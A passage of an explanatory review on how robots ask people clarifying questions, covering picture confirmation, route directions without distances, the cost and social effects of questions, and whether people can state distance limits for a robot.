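The questions seem to account for nearly all of the improvement in the match, since the scores for Gemini's own pictures rose from 1.40 to 2.97 once it had the answers. But without the answers, Gemini had no way to determine what the participants wanted. A better comparison would have let the participants write a few more sentences to Gemini.

Even with questions, the average rating for the match was slightly below the middle of the scale. Either CLARA still misinterpreted people's instructions, or it interpreted them correctly but drew the scene badly. A drawback of asking people to confirm a picture is that they may reject a good plan because of a bad drawing. The work dates from early 2025, and newer image models would probably draw the scenes better, but no robot has yet tidied a desk this way.

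### Directions without distances

A robot may also ask where a place or person is, and the answer could include a distance. In *I Can't Help Myself!*, Liang, Ricci and colleagues (2025) drove a robot by remote control around two university buildings and had it ask strangers for directions to places 2 to 20 metres away. In all, 111 people gave directions and agreed to let the researchers use them.

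The researchers separated directions that give a distance or an angle from those that leave the robot to work out how far to go, such as "go straight" or "turn at the first doors on the left". Some people also pointed, and a robot that misses the gesture cannot tell which direction "that way" refers to. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people first gave distances and angles but switched to landmarks as the conversation went on.

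In Sacco, Scofano and colleagues' *Robots Ask the Way* (2026), a robot searches a simulated home for one resident and asks other people whether they have seen her. Twenty participants each looked at pictures of 50 such encounters and told the robot what they knew. Their answers tended to leave out exact distances, directions or times. Some gave a time but no distance, as in "I met him 10 seconds ago". A language model given the same encounters wrote phrases such as "about 3 meters in front of me".

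The missing details made little difference. The robot counted as successful if it found the right person and then followed her at a safe distance.

| What the robot received | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% |
| Exact data | 24% |
| Sentences by a language model | 20% |
| Sentences by people | 23% |

The result for people comes from only 100 runs, so the 3-point lead over the language model could be due to chance. Success also depended little on knowing the missing person's location. When Sacco and colleagues removed it from the exact data, the success rate fell only from 24 to 20 per cent. With either kind of sentence, the robot's estimate of her location had an average error of about 2.5, presumably in metres, even when the bystander had seen her. An error that size is small enough for choosing a room to search, but too large for deciding how far to stay from a staircase.

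### Annoyance, refusals and unintended signals

A student who worked on Baxter said in Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017) that the robot shouldn't ask when it is certain, because a needless question "just takes up time". But a question can also save time. In the simulated home, the robot that asked bystanders took about 572 steps to find the person, including the time it spent asking, compared with 618 for one that searched alone.

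People don't always mind extra questions. Yedidsion's *Natural Language Understanding for Robots with Dialog Learning and Language Grounding* summarises a 2017 experiment by Thomason and colleagues in which an agent asked off-topic questions to prepare for later requests. The agent became more accurate at finding objects, and people rated it as more fun to interact with. They might feel differently about a robot that did this every day.

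Strangers in a corridor are less predictable than volunteers. Liang and colleagues describe angry outbursts and several forms of rejection. People who ignored the robot or turned it down never became participants, so all 111 participants were willing to help. This bias is stronger in laboratory studies, where everyone has agreed to answer. Success rates from these studies are weak evidence of how often a robot in a public place would get an answer.

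Jackson and Williams found that when a robot asks for details about an improper request, it can seem willing to carry the request out, and this can shift people's judgement of whether the request is acceptable. Suppose a child tells the robot to throw a cup at her brother, and there are two cups within reach. "The blue one or the white one?" is a good question by the standard of information gain, but it implies that the robot will throw one. The robot should decide whether to do the task before it asks for details.

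Questions about distance could have a similar effect. "May I pass 30 cm from the stairs?" suggests that the robot has checked and that 30 cm is reasonable. Someone who gave the instruction without a figure in mind may accept 30 cm for that reason.

### Which object, and how much

Eight of the studies described here tested questions or requests for help from a robot or similar system. The table shows what the system in each study needed to find out.

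| Study | Setting | What the robot or system needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Tellex and colleagues | Real robots | Nothing (it had to make clear which part it needed moved) |
| Thomason and colleagues | Object retrieval | Which object |
| Whitney and colleagues | Real robot | Which object |
| Oyama and colleagues | Real robot | Which object |
| Terashima and colleagues | Online test | Which object |
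| Bekris and colleagues | Chatbot | Where objects should go |
| Liang and colleagues | Robot driven remotely | How to reach a place |
| Sacco and colleagues | Simulation | Where a person was |

In five of the eight studies, counting the one with the furniture robots, the difficulty was working out which object somebody meant. In the other three, it was working out a location, a route or an arrangement. None of the robots asked how close, how fast or how hard they should move. People could have given distances in the last two studies, but these would have been facts about the building or its occupants, not preferences about how the robot should behave.

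Researchers have a practical reason to prefer questions about objects. It is easier to check whether the robot fetched the right spoon than whether it was careful enough. The main exception is *Asking Smarter Questions*, in which people compared distances, but based on preferences the researchers had given them.

Evidence on whether people can answer questions about amounts is therefore indirect. The participants who said "10 seconds ago" could use numbers, yet they left out distances. Size, the only feature in the memorability survey that is a matter of amount, came last every time. People can say how comfortable they are with a robot at a given distance, but in the corridor experiment with Pepper their answers changed with the distances they had just experienced. Most people can probably tell a robot that it is too close, but it is much less certain that they can say in advance how many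 centimetres would be enough, or that they would give the same figure a week later.

That suggests showing people something instead of asking them for a number. Human listeners often offer a guess for the speaker to confirm, and Baxter's "this one?" and CLARA's picture work the same way. For the stairs, the robot could project its planned path onto the floor or let the resident draw a boundary on a map. None of these experiments compared either method with asking for a number, so the argument for them is by analogy.

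The two methods would also give the robot different information. If the resident approves a path 1.5 m from the stairs, the robot learns that 1.5 m is acceptable, but not whether 0.5 m would have been. If her limit is between 0.2 and 1.8 m, the robot could narrow it to a 20 cm range with three yes-or-no questions, each about the middle of the remaining range, provided that she answers consistently. A drawn boundary gives the limit in one step, but only as accurately as she can draw it. Neither method covers speed, so she may approve a path and still be alarmed when the robot takes it at 1.5 m/s.

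In a direct test, researchers would ask the same people to give a number, draw a boundary and judge several projected paths. The robot would then drive past the stairs according to each answer, and the researchers would count how often people stopped it or asked for more room. They would have to vary the order, because earlier passes can affect later answers.
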